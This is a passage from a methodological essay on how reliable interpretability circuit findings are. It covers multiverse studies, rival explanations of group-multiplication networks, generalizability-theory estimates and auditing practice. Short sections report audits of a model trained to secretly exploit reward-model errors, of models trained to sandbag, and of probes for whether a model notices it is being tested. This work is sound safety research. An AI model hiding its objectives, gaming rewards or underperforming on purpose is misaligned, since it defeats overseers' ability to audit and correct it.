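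When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 0.27. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 0.42, so circuit discovery does find something about the model. Without this size matching, random circuits had appeared more stable than discovered ones.

| Edges in circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
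| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

The table, which gives six of the ten sizes, shows that the 0.27 flip rate is an average over two very different groups. For same-size pairs, the rate is zero among circuits of 5,000 edges or more and about 0.45 among smaller ones. The reviewer's two circuits had 400 edges each, and the closest sizes in the table have flip rates of 0.43 and 0.51. The comparison with random circuits also stops being informative at 500 edges, because a random draw touches so many components that it nearly always leads to the same statement.

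### Why the metric changes the statement

Mahale also held each choice fixed in turn to see which contributed most to the disagreement. Fixing the metric lowered the flip rate from 0.73 to 0.59. Fixing the ablation or the scoring objective lowered it only to 0.70, and fixing the seed made almost no difference. But the metric accounted for 0.7% of the variance in log circuit size, while the pairing of ablation and corrupted prompt accounted for 78.8%.

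The effect on circuit size is as expected from Miller and colleagues' argument. A circuit needs enough edges to restore the information the model loses. Replacing activations with their averages over very similar sentences removes little information, while replacing them with zeros removes all of it. The loss depends on the ablation and the corrupted prompts together, so the variance in circuit size comes mainly from their combination.

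Once the edges have scores, the metric and the threshold together determine how many edges to keep, or whether any circuit is good enough. The four metrics differed greatly in how often no circuit was good enough. This happened in only 13 of 3,960 analyses with comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, but in 78% with sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. The rate was 68% for the logit difference and 63% for KL divergence, which measures change in the model's whole set of next-word probabilities.

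Each metric therefore leaves a different mix of ablations and corrupted prompts among the surviving analyses. Two analyses with the same metric probably agree more often partly because they come from the same mix. The variance calculation accounts for ablation and corruption first, so it attributes very little of the variance to the metric. The uneven failures also affect the 0.59 figure, because 77% of the remaining pairs use comprehensiveness when the metric is held fixed. The figure therefore mostly describes agreement within that one metric.

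Mahale concludes that standardising the ablation would resolve almost none of the disagreement between statements. That is true of the ablation alone, but the variance in size comes from the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts, and Mahale's comparison fixed only one of these at a time. Fixing both might well reduce the flip rate more than fixing the metric, since holding size constant had a larger effect than any single choice in the grid. A standards body would want to know the flip rate with both fixed before deciding what to standardise.

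The failures also make it hard to interpret 73% as the chance that two competent analysts would disagree. More than half of the planned analyses produced no statement, and comprehensiveness, one of four metrics, accounted for 52% of those that did. Real analysts wouldn't choose that metric half the time or give up when a method returned nothing. Mahale set the rule in advance and reports the failures, but the narrow confidence interval around the flip rate (0.725 to 0.738) covers only uncertainty within this grid.

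Mahale also calls the flip rate a lower bound, because the grid omits some defensible methods, such as the newer optimal ablation. But adding methods could lower the flip rate if they mostly produced the most common statement.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160m, with 924 combinations of scoring method and prompts, but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026. No results seem to have appeared since. Larger models have more components, and Mahale says it isn't obvious whether that would raise or lower the flip rate.

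### Do the circuits do the same job anyway?

Mahale concludes that the different circuits are not interchangeable versions of the same mechanism, unlike those Bayat Makou and colleagues studied for copying in Pythia. If they were interchangeable, the disagreement would be about how to draw the circuit, not about how the model works. Mahale tested this by checking whether circuits got the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, calculated here on right and wrong answers instead of edges, was only 0.015, close to the zero expected if their successes were unrelated.

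The low kappa for the smallest circuits has a simpler explanation. Their accuracy was about 51%, close to what guessing between the two names would give. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time and have a kappa of about zero, so their kappa wouldn't show how either would do the task.

The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends almost entirely on whether they make the same few mistakes. If two circuits each fail on 5% of prompts and their failures are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of zero. They are interchangeable for many purposes, but the difference in which prompts they fail on could matter in a safety case about rare failures.

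The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found suggest that a low kappa can accompany successful transfer. In the four larger models, the circuits were right on 88–96% of prompts from their own frequency band. If their mistakes were unrelated, agreement would be about 79–92%. The observed agreement was 78–93%, so kappa would probably be low here too. Yet the circuits worked almost as well on new draws and other bands as on the prompts used to find them.

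Another difference is that Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. Both could be right if circuits are interchangeable when the same method finds them but not when different methods do. A side experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues supports this. In their largest model, ACDC's circuits reached 88% accuracy, but EAP-IG's circuits of the same size reached 2% and needed five times as many edges to do at least half as well as the full model.

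So kappa doesn't settle the matter. A better test would use only pairs of circuits that both perform the task well, and run each circuit with the ablation and corrupted prompts used to find the other. If both still performed well, the disagreement between their statements would be mostly about description.

### Which choices belong in one grid

Multiverse studies in other fields have run into the same difficulty. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's argument that most such studies never justify the alternatives they include. Mahale required every option to come from a published implementation. This ensures that someone has used each option, but two published methods can still answer different questions, and then their disagreement doesn't mean that either is wrong.

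In generalizability theory's terms, a choice belongs in the grid as a random facet only if changing it doesn't change the meaning of the claim. Otherwise, researchers should hold it fixed and name it. The seed and the sample of prompts are random facets for almost any claim about a circuit, because nobody has a reason to prefer one draw of names in the prompts to another.

EAP and EAP-IG both approximate exact patching, but one may be more accurate than the other. A team can patch a few hundred edges exactly and keep whichever approximation comes closer to those results. Averaging the two would mix good estimates with bad ones.

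Some claims depend little on the choice of threshold. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved ACDC's threshold one step up or down, circuit size changed by a factor of two to three, but the share of the benefit that carried over to other bands changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. A claim about what the circuit does could still hold after that change, but a claim that the circuit is "sparse" might not, and Mahale's statements include a claim of that kind.

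The choice between the sum and the median of an edge's effects across prompts made little difference in GPT-2 small. But the two are not equivalent for a developer worried about rare behaviour. A sum reflects the edge's total effect, including on unusual prompts, whereas a median describes the typical prompt and can drop edges that matter in rare cases.

Changing the ablation method or the corrupted prompts usually changes the question being tested, and so does choosing between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If a developer claims that a safeguard stops a behaviour by disabling a circuit, the test is whether removing the circuit stops the behaviour. If the developer claims that the circuit is the whole mechanism, the circuit must also produce the behaviour alone. In Mahale's grid, nearly every analysis could find a circuit that passed the removal type of test, but fewer than a quarter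 could find one that passed the type that requires it to work alone, so evidence for one claim can't replace evidence for the other.

Miller and colleagues add that the test should match the form of the claim. A circuit described as edges should be tested by ablating edges, and one described at particular word positions should be tested by ablating at those positions. A developer who can justify these choices may fix them and report a reliability coefficient that applies only to that claim. If the developer can't justify using averages instead of zeros, the reviewer should expect another team to choose differently and should count the disagreement between the two teams' results as part of the error.

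## Whether different analysts reach the same conclusion

Mahale's grid simulates different analysts by varying their settings, but human analysts also choose which question to ask, decide what role a component plays and judge when to stop looking. On the name task, a team that stopped a little earlier than Wang and colleagues might have published a circuit without the backup heads.

Several analysts need to study the same thing independently before we can estimate how much of the variance in their conclusions comes from the analyst. Interpretability has little evidence of this kind.

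### Two explanations of the same small network

The best-documented disagreement is about networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Applying one permutation after another gives the same result as a single permutation, which the network has to predict. The task is called group multiplication because mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a group. The networks have a single hidden layer and learn the task almost perfectly.

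Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by a trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal:

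score of c = trace of [ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c⁻¹)]

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. When c is the right answer, the three permutations cancel out and the trace is as large as possible.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same task and network design but found a different algorithm. They noticed that a typical neuron treats whole classes of permutations, called cosets, alike. One such coset is all the permutations that put a particular object in a particular place. The neuron receives one number from each input, and the two numbers cancel if and only if the combined permutation belongs to a certain coset. If the neuron fires, every answer in that coset must be wrong, and enough such neurons together rule out all answers but one.

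### Why both accounts fitted the evidence

In the network they studied most closely, Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores and nearly all the variance in the input weights. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the matrix product for the larger representation, the network did worse than random guessing.

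Stander and colleagues measured how nearly constant each neuron's input is within a coset:

coset concentration = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (total variance)

A value near 0 means the neuron barely distinguishes between members of the same coset. The study included 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six. More than 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1 for some set of cosets, and most of those scored below one millionth. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

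Both sets of measurements can be right. Apart from a simple odd-or-even representation, the networks most often learned one whose trace is one less than the number of objects that c and the right answer put in the same place. The number of those objects equals the number of cosets the two permutations share, so both accounts predict the same pattern of output scores. Stander and colleagues accept that the scores follow this pattern but dispute the explanation, because they found no sign that the network stores or multiplies matrices, except in the odd-or-even case, where each matrix is a single number.

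They also ran experiments meant to break the network in ways their coset account predicted. In one, they changed the neurons so that negative inputs became positive instead of zero. The network's error fell, which they said the matrix account doesn't predict. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiments on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Those networks can't be using the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the group has no smaller groups inside it to form cosets from. The results still went in the same directions as before. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although it could have been undermined if the experiments had failed.

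Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves (for the most common large representation, five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space), and each neuron measures one of these vectors along a particular direction. A neuron's input has this form exactly when it has both of the properties the earlier teams reported. The two teams had therefore described the neurons correctly, but neither had fully worked out how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the hidden layer multiplies matrices, and Stander and colleagues' account fitted many sets of weights, some of which would do the task badly.

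Lan and colleagues call the two results incomparable because the methods differed, although the task and network design were identical. The teams reported different but compatible properties and inferred incompatible algorithms from them. Repeating either team's measurements would probably have given similar numbers, so a reliability coefficient for those measurements could have been close to 1 even though the conclusions contradicted each other. Testing a grid of settings would not have revealed the contradiction either.

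### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also proposed a stricter test, in which an explanation has to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates the largest possible difference between the real network's scores and the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

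They applied the test to 100 networks trained on five objects. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and the program ran in about a third of the time needed to try every input. Their explanation guaranteed nothing for most of the other networks. They claim to understand only about half of the 100.

The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the program may use the explanation poorly. They also wrote the program for the rival explanation themselves. But the test exposed gaps that ablations had missed, including some in their own explanation.

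These three papers can't show how often independent teams disagree, because the later teams had read the earlier work and each team trained its own networks. Differences between the training runs probably didn't cause the dispute, since Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found both properties in every network they examined. The dispute is still a warning, because the teams disagreed about networks far simpler than GPT-2 small.

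### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the nearest thing to a replicated audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

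The success of all three teams with full access is encouraging, but three teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If such teams succeeded only 37% of the time, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered.

The game also used a single model, which did have a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often teams would report an objective that wasn't there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) addresses false alarms by mixing ordinary models with models trained to underperform on purpose. The auditors couldn't reliably tell them apart. But the study had only one team of auditors, so it couldn't test whether a second team would have suspected the same models.

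Two teams could also name the same objective but disagree about every connection in the mechanism that carries it out. Marks and colleagues knew the right answer because they had trained the objective into the model, and a team could find it by reading the training data without examining the model's components. If a safety case claims only that a model has no hidden objective, agreement like that in the auditing game is relevant evidence. If it claims that a safeguard disables the mechanism behind the objective, the teams would also have to agree on what that mechanism is, or at least show that the safeguard works on each team's version.

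### When 78% agreement is no better than chance

Analysts can also disagree about whether an explanation is good. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores statistics about a model's components in "Manifestation Units" and answers questions about those components in plain language. Nine people rated its explanations on a five-point scale for seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness.

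Two raters scoring explanations of an image-generating model were within one point of each other 78.4% of the time. But the average intraclass correlation for a single rater (equivalent to the dependability coefficient, Φ, with one rater) was 0.066, meaning that only about 7% of the variance in one person's ratings reflected differences between the explanations.

Both figures can hold because most of the ratings were high. Suppose two raters ignored the explanations and rated at random, giving a 5 in 35% of cases, a 4 in 40%, a 3 in 20% and a 2 in 5%. They would match exactly 32.5% of the time and be within one point 78.5% of the time, with an intraclass correlation of zero and an average rating of 4.05. The real raters matched exactly 32.1% of the time, and their average rating was 4.01. Raters could therefore reach about 78% agreement within one point without reading the explanations.

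Chouman and colleagues attribute the low correlation to experts being stricter than beginners; experts' ratings for this model were 0.41 points lower on average. Differences in strictness do reduce this type of correlation, but gaps of the size reported between beginners, intermediates and experts would account for only about 0.03 of the total variance of about 0.75 in the invented example. If strictness were the main problem, the raters should have ranked the seven qualities in a similar order. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement, was only 0.26 for this model and 0.08 for a second one.

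The raters may not be to blame, because one system wrote all the explanations, and if they were about equally good, there was little to detect. Mixing in some deliberately false explanations would have shown whether the raters could spot them. The raters were also judging finished text, not looking for circuits, so the figures can't be applied to circuit research. But a reviewer who reads in a safety case that experts agreed "within one point" should ask how often they would have agreed that closely by chance.

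### Replacing human analysts with AI

Hiring a dozen teams to analyse the same model would be slow and expensive, but social scientists have occasionally had several teams analyse the same dataset. In one project, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias, and nine did not.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this with AI agents. They used three datasets, including the one on referees, and told each agent which hypothesis to test and which quantity to estimate. The agents made the remaining choices themselves. The researchers used four language models from 2025 and five sets of instructions, which ranged from sceptical of the hypothesis to openly encouraging the agent to search for support. A separate AI auditor passed 67% of the 4,946 runs.

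Agents given the same data often reached opposite conclusions, even among the runs that passed. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The effect of instructions matters for safety cases because the developer who commissions an analysis usually has a preferred answer. An analyst who keeps trying methods until the model looks safe could do a lot of harm, even if simply expecting the model to be safe does little.

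The same design would work for circuits. Each agent would get a model and a behaviour, and return a list of edges and a short explanation. Researchers could then repeat the exercise with other agents to estimate how much of the variance comes from the analyst, at a small fraction of the cost of human teams.

The main objection is that copies of one model share its training and therefore its mistakes. Suppose the variance between different AI models' results is 3 and the variance between runs of the same model is 1. A team that ran one model a hundred times would measure only the variance of 1 and conclude that analysts mostly agree. Using several models helps, but they may all have learned the same habits from published papers, so the estimate of disagreement is probably still too low for human analysts. The auditor can share those habits too. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5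 as the auditor and as one of the four analysts, and it rejected 18% of that model's runs, compared with 26–48% for the others. The lower rate could mean that Claude was the best analyst or that the auditor missed mistakes it also makes.

Agents can also recall published findings instead of analysing the data, as some did in pilot runs. A hundred agents asked about the name task could agree perfectly by reciting Wang and colleagues' circuit, so a fair test needs behaviours that nobody has written about.

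### What auditors could check

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines for auditing interpretability studies. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work, and debate which checks should become standard. They had not yet tried the platform when they published the proposal, and they stress that passing a checklist wouldn't prove a study correct.

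Their draft procedure for a patching study has ten steps. Auditors define the behaviour, collect the code and prompts, check that the corrupted prompts are realistic, reproduce some of the results, and test whether the conclusion holds under other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompt sets. In their invented example, a hospital relies on a study of how a model recognises the symptoms of a heart attack. The auditors reproduce the main results with new seeds and equivalent prompts. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference, several of the supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the study's central claim even though its results replicated.

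Most of these steps would not have settled the dispute over group multiplication, because both teams had run ablations and studied many networks. Lan and colleagues also recommend negative controls, which would have been more useful. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran such a control by testing networks that couldn't be using cosets, and showed that the earlier experiments couldn't distinguish between the two accounts.

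The ten steps don't include a second analyst who starts from scratch. None of these studies had several teams independently work out the circuit for the same behaviour in the same model, so they don't show how much of the error comes from the analyst. An auditor could begin to find out by giving a second team the model and a description of the behaviour, and having it write down its explanation before it sees the developer's.

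## How to estimate a reliability coefficient for a circuit

Nobody seems to have published a full generalizability study of a circuit, with crossed facets, estimates of every variance component and a coefficient for the edges. The most complete study of this kind in interpretability is Noël's, on probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Most of its design would carry over to circuits.

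### Thirty-six ways to build one probe

To build such a probe, researchers record a model's internal activity on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use. They average the activity for each set and take the difference between the averages as a direction. They then measure how well that direction separates two new sets of prompts, test questions and real user requests, and report the result from the best layer as the model's score.

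This recipe doesn't specify how to announce an evaluation. Noël wrote six announcements, including one that human supervisors are watching a trial, and six descriptions of ordinary use, such as a private chat or a half-finished job for a user. Combining each announcement with each description gave 36 pairs of framings, all used with the same task text. Noël built a probe from every pair for each of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and split the test items into four blocks. The models are the objects of measurement, and the framings and item blocks are facets.

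With one pair of framings, scores rose with model size (a correlation of 0.94). Changing only the description of ordinary use reversed the trend (−0.82). Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Correlations based on four models usually consist mostly of noise, so Noël recalculated each pair's trend on separate halves of the items. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for using half the items, so the trends depend mainly on the framings.

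The model accounts for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. For one pair of framings and one sample of items, Eρ² is 0.018 and Φ is 0.014. Adding test items barely improves reliability because the model-by-framing component is 13.4 times the model-by-item component. Unlimited items with one pair would raise Eρ² only to 0.021, whereas unlimited pairs with one sample of items would raise it to 0.541. The figures of 0.014 and 0.541 fit the reported components only if one sample of items means all four blocks. If it means one block, the limit for unlimited pairs would be about 0.22, still ten times the limit for unlimited items.

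Noël then added the 12 implementations of the published method as another facet. Implementation became the largest component, at 27.5% of the variance. Some of the implementation choices look trivial, such as the type of line break in the prompt file, but at one point in the project changing it reversed the sign of a main result.

### Why a flat list more than doubles the coefficient

Each evaluation framing appears in six of the 36 pairs, so the pairs are not independent draws. If a framing happens to favour one model, it does so in all six of its pairs. Averaging over the 36 pairs therefore divides the model-by-evaluation-framing variance by six, not by 36.

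Suppose the variance between models is 1, the model-by-evaluation-framing variance is 6, and nothing else varies. The error in a model's average is 6/6, or 1, so the coefficient is 1/2, or 0.50. An analysis that treats the pairs as a flat list assumes 35 independent comparisons between them, although only five exist. It underestimates the error by:

(1 − 5/35) × 6/6 = 0.86

The flat analysis attributes that 0.86 to the models, so the coefficient becomes 1.86/2, or 0.93. In Noël's data, the full design has a coefficient of 0.257 when analysed as crossed and 0.629 when analysed as a flat list.

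Circuit researchers could easily make this mistake. A thousand sentences for the name task, generated from 15 templates, contain only 15 draws of sentence structure. In the earlier example, where the edge-by-template variance is 6, the templates contribute 6/15, or 0.4, to the error, but a flat analysis of the sentences would put that contribution near 6/1,000. Someone who receives only the list of sentences can't correct this, so the team has to report how it generated the sentences.

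### Nine framings, 56, or no number at all

Noël recommends about nine pairs of framings to reach a reliability coefficient of 0.80, the conventional standard. That figure depends on models differing as much as their published scores do. The published scores for these four models span 0.102, but their averages over the 36 pairs span only 0.023. With the model variance Noël measured, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.541, however many pairs are used. When Noël treated the two kinds of framing as separate facets, the requirement rose to 56 evaluation framings.

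The number also depends on which models are compared. Noël repeated the study on two other families, using six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Calculated the same way for each family, the coefficient for a single pair was 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. For OLMo-2, ten pairs would be enough without any assumption about published scores. These estimates are all rough because each family has so few models. The recommendation to vary the framings before adding items is better supported, since the model-by-framing component was larger than the model-by-item component in every family.

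### What circuit researchers have measured so far

Several circuit studies contain part of what a generalizability study needs. Mahale estimated variance components for a circuit's size but not for which edges it contains. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise reported variance shares for summaries of a circuit's structure. Wu and colleagues redrew the prompts and compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard index, which doesn't separate the sources of disagreement.

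*CircuitKIT* offers an optional reliability index for circuit-based interventions. The index combines how well component rankings agree between runs, how steady the intervention's effect is, and how large that effect is. Including the size of the effect is questionable, because an intervention with a small but perfectly repeatable effect would get a low index. *CircuitKIT* leaves measuring the variation in rankings and effects at scale to future work.

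The closest study outside circuits and probes examines automated descriptions of learned features. One language model describes what activates a feature, and another tests whether the description predicts when the feature is active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the text, the sample of examples, the model writing the description and the description's wording. On one test, the features' scores had a reliability of 0.86 to 0.93 when only the wording changed, but about zero when only the examples changed. Because they changed one thing at a time, they couldn't estimate how the choices interact, such as whether the sample of examples matters more with one describing model than another.

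### Setting up a study of edges

A team should start with the exact claim. Suppose a developer says that certain edges matter most to how GPT-2 small completes sentences with a repeated name. The claim ranks edges, so edges are the objects of measurement. The team then lists every choice another competent team might have made differently and decides whether the claim is meant to hold across those differences.

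| Facet | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence template | Random | The claim covers sentences that nobody has tested |
| Names and places | Random | Nobody has a reason to prefer one draw |
| Metric | Random | The claim is about behaviour, not one measure of it |
| Ablation and corrupted prompts | Fixed | The developer can justify the information they remove |
| Training run | Fixed | The claim concerns one deployed model |
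| Analyst | Fixed by necessity | Only one team did the work |

The last row is a limitation, and the team should report it as one. The coefficient will not cover disagreement between analysts.

The team should write this table before looking at the results, because changing one facet from random to fixed can turn a poor coefficient into a good one. Noël describes a similar problem with an analysis that at first required 75% agreement on a trend's sign and found 70%. Noël then switched to a different measure and cut-off, which reversed the verdict, but later withdrew the change because it was made after the result was known.

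Next the team crosses the random facets by scoring every edge with every metric on prompts from every template. The usual methods already score each edge on each prompt before averaging, as Méloux and colleagues describe, so a team that saves those scores has most of the data it needs. Extra metrics require extra runs.

Metrics come in different units, and the edge-by-metric component would mostly reflect those units unless the scores are on a common scale. The team can put them on one by dividing each metric's scores by their standard deviation. Eρ² still makes sense after this rescaling, but Φ is of little use for a threshold in the original units. If the selection rule ignores the sign of a score, the team should analyse absolute scores, because otherwise two equally important edges with opposite effects will look very different.

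### From scores to variance components

The older way to estimate the components uses expected mean squares. A mean square measures how much the data vary in one respect. For edges, it is the variance of the edges' averages multiplied by the number of scores in each average. Each mean square mixes several components in known proportions, so the team can recover them by subtraction. With e for edge, s for prompt sample and m for metric, the formulas in Brennan's teaching module become:

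σ²(esm) = MS(esm)

σ²(es) = [MS(es) − MS(esm)] / n_m

σ²(em) = [MS(em) − MS(esm)] / n_s

σ²(e) = [MS(e) − MS(es) − MS(em) + MS(esm)] / (n_s × n_m)

Suppose a team uses ten prompt samples and four metrics, and finds mean squares of 201 for edges, 11 for edge by sample, 33 for edge by metric and 3 for the residual. The residual variance component is 3, edge by sample is (11 − 3)/4 = 2, edge by metric is (33 − 3)/10 = 3, and edge is (201 − 11 − 33 + 3)/40 = 4. These are the components in the invented example used earlier to compare designs, and they give an Eρ² of 0.80 for this team's design.

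The arithmetic is quick even with millions of scores, but it needs a complete grid. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead finds the variance components that best fit the data after allowing for the estimated averages, and it can handle missing scores. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), notes that maximum likelihood and expected mean squares usually give very similar results unless a component is estimated as negative.

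REML can't correct for all missing data. For example, more than half of Mahale's analyses returned no circuit, and the circuits found in the rest aren't representative of the missing ones. Analysing the edge scores is better because they exist even when no circuit passes.

### What a negative variance means

The estimate of a variance can be negative even though the variance itself can't. If the mean square for edge by sample had been 2.6 instead of 11, the formula would give (2.6 − 3)/4, or −0.1. *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components* (Thompson, 1962) proposed a restricted likelihood method to avoid such results. In modern software, restricted maximum likelihood (REML) holds these estimates at zero, according to SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure*, which lists chance and outliers among the causes of negative estimates.

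Holding the estimate at zero tidies the output but adds no information. According to course notes from Iowa State University, a component estimated at zero drops out of the model, which can leave the wrong analysis. For example, a team that estimated zero edge-by-template variance from three templates might then treat all its sentences as independent. The usual practice is to use zero when planning later designs, but the team should still report the original estimate with an interval. If the interval reaches well above zero, the component could be large.

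A negative estimate sometimes means the statistical model is wrong. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the examples for the larger of their two language models, two tests had reliabilities of −0.05 and −0.08, with 95% intervals entirely below zero. Their formula is a more likely cause than the one they give, which is that the rankings are less consistent than chance. The formula has no separate term for a shift shared by every feature in a draw. In the smaller model, which also had slightly negative values, the average score on one test was 0.52 for one draw and 0.08 for another. A shared shift adds to the variation within each feature but not to the variation between features, which pushes the estimate below zero. Treating the draw as a crossed facet would have separated this shift from the other variation within each feature.

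### Yes-or-no decisions

Published circuits often come without scores, as a list of edges. Each edge is then a 1 or a 0 in each analysis, and a mixed logistic model is the natural choice. It describes the log-odds that an analysis keeps an edge, where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of keeping it divided by the chance of dropping it:

log-odds of keeping = average + edge + sample + metric + edge-by-sample + edge-by-metric

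Every term except the average is a random effect with its own variance. The remaining randomness in a single decision has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, on this scale. If the edge variance is 6, edge by sample is 1 and edge by metric is 2, the coefficient for one analysis is:

6 / (6 + 1 + 2 + 3.29) = 0.49

Averaging over ten samples and four metrics would raise the coefficient to 0.90. These figures describe the reliability of an edge's tendency to be kept, not the agreement between two finished lists of edges, which Cohen's kappa or Nogueira and colleagues' stability measure captures more directly.

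The model fits circuits imperfectly. It treats decisions as independent once the random effects are known, but a rule that keeps exactly 400 edges has to drop one whenever it adds another. It also assumes that the edges' log-odds follow a bell curve. In a real graph, nearly all edges cluster at the bottom because no analysis keeps them, and we can't tell from the data whether their chance of selection is one in a thousand or one in a billion. If the scores are available, the team should analyse those first.

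### Thousands of edges that nobody selects

Adding objects that are obviously different increases the variance between objects. This raises every coefficient in this section, not just the logistic one, without improving any measurement.

Suppose 800 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges are plausible members of a circuit. Their true scores average 5 with a variance of 1, and the error variance is 4, so the reliability among them is 1/5, or 0.20. The other 31,691 edges always score 0. Across all the edges, the variance of the true scores is 0.625, nearly all of it from the difference between the plausible edges and the rest. The error variance is only 0.098, because most edges have no error. The reliability over the whole graph is therefore 0.625/0.723, or 0.86.

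Lists of edges have the same problem. Suppose each analysis keeps each of the 800 plausible edges with probability 1/2 and always drops the others.

| What the team analyses | Reliability among 800 plausible edges | Reliability over all 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Kept or dropped, by coin toss | 0 | 0.49 |

The reviewer's two circuits had 400 edges each, with 250 in common and a kappa of 0.62. Two teams would also share 250 edges on average if each picked 400 at random from the same shortlist of 640. A kappa of 0.62 could therefore mean that the teams agree completely on the shortlist but agree no more than chance on which edges to pick from it.

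Real graphs look much like the example. In GPT-2 small, 32,027 edges appeared in none of the 330 Greater-Than circuits that Méloux and colleagues produced. Agreement about those edges is a real finding, so a developer who claims only that most of the model plays no part in a behaviour can use the coefficient for the whole graph. A developer who claims that a particular edge belongs in the circuit needs the coefficient for the plausible edges.

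Noël found the same effect with models. In a comparison across families using one pair of framings, the coefficient was 0.00002 with seven models from three families. Adding three models from a fourth family raised it to 0.640. The added models all had fewer than two billion parameters, and this difference in size from the other families increased the variance between families. Noël declined to report 0.640 as a reliability.

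The team can fix this by estimating the coefficient separately for different groups of objects. Gui did this for automated essay marking, grouping essays by how unpredictable their wording was, and found a Φ of 0.88 for the most predictable group and 0.84 for the least. The difference between groups is likely to be far larger for circuits. The team should choose its plausible edges using a separate set of prompts. If it instead picked the edges on which its own analyses disagreed, the coefficient would come out too low.

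### Five models and 60,112 results

A coefficient also needs an uncertainty interval, which depends on how many different models, benchmarks or other conditions the study included. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports 60,112 scored results, but its coefficient for comparing models is 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The analysis reduces those results to 80 averages, one for each combination of model, benchmark and scaffold. Adding questions would make each average more precise but would not increase the number of models beyond five.

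The estimate also changed a lot with the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.00 on the data before exclusions, and 0.37 with REML, which made it possible to include a sixth model with missing results. In the main analysis, the model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 59% of the variance, so the models' order depended heavily on which four benchmarks the study used.

Even perfect measurement wouldn't have helped much. If a study could observe each level's effect without error, and the effects followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for their variance would still be wide:

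| Levels in the study | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 0.87 | 1.15 |

A study of edges has many objects of measurement, so it can estimate edge variance precisely. Its estimates for metrics and templates are less precise. With only four metrics, a team learns very little about how much the choice of metric shifts all the scores, and Φ depends on that shift.

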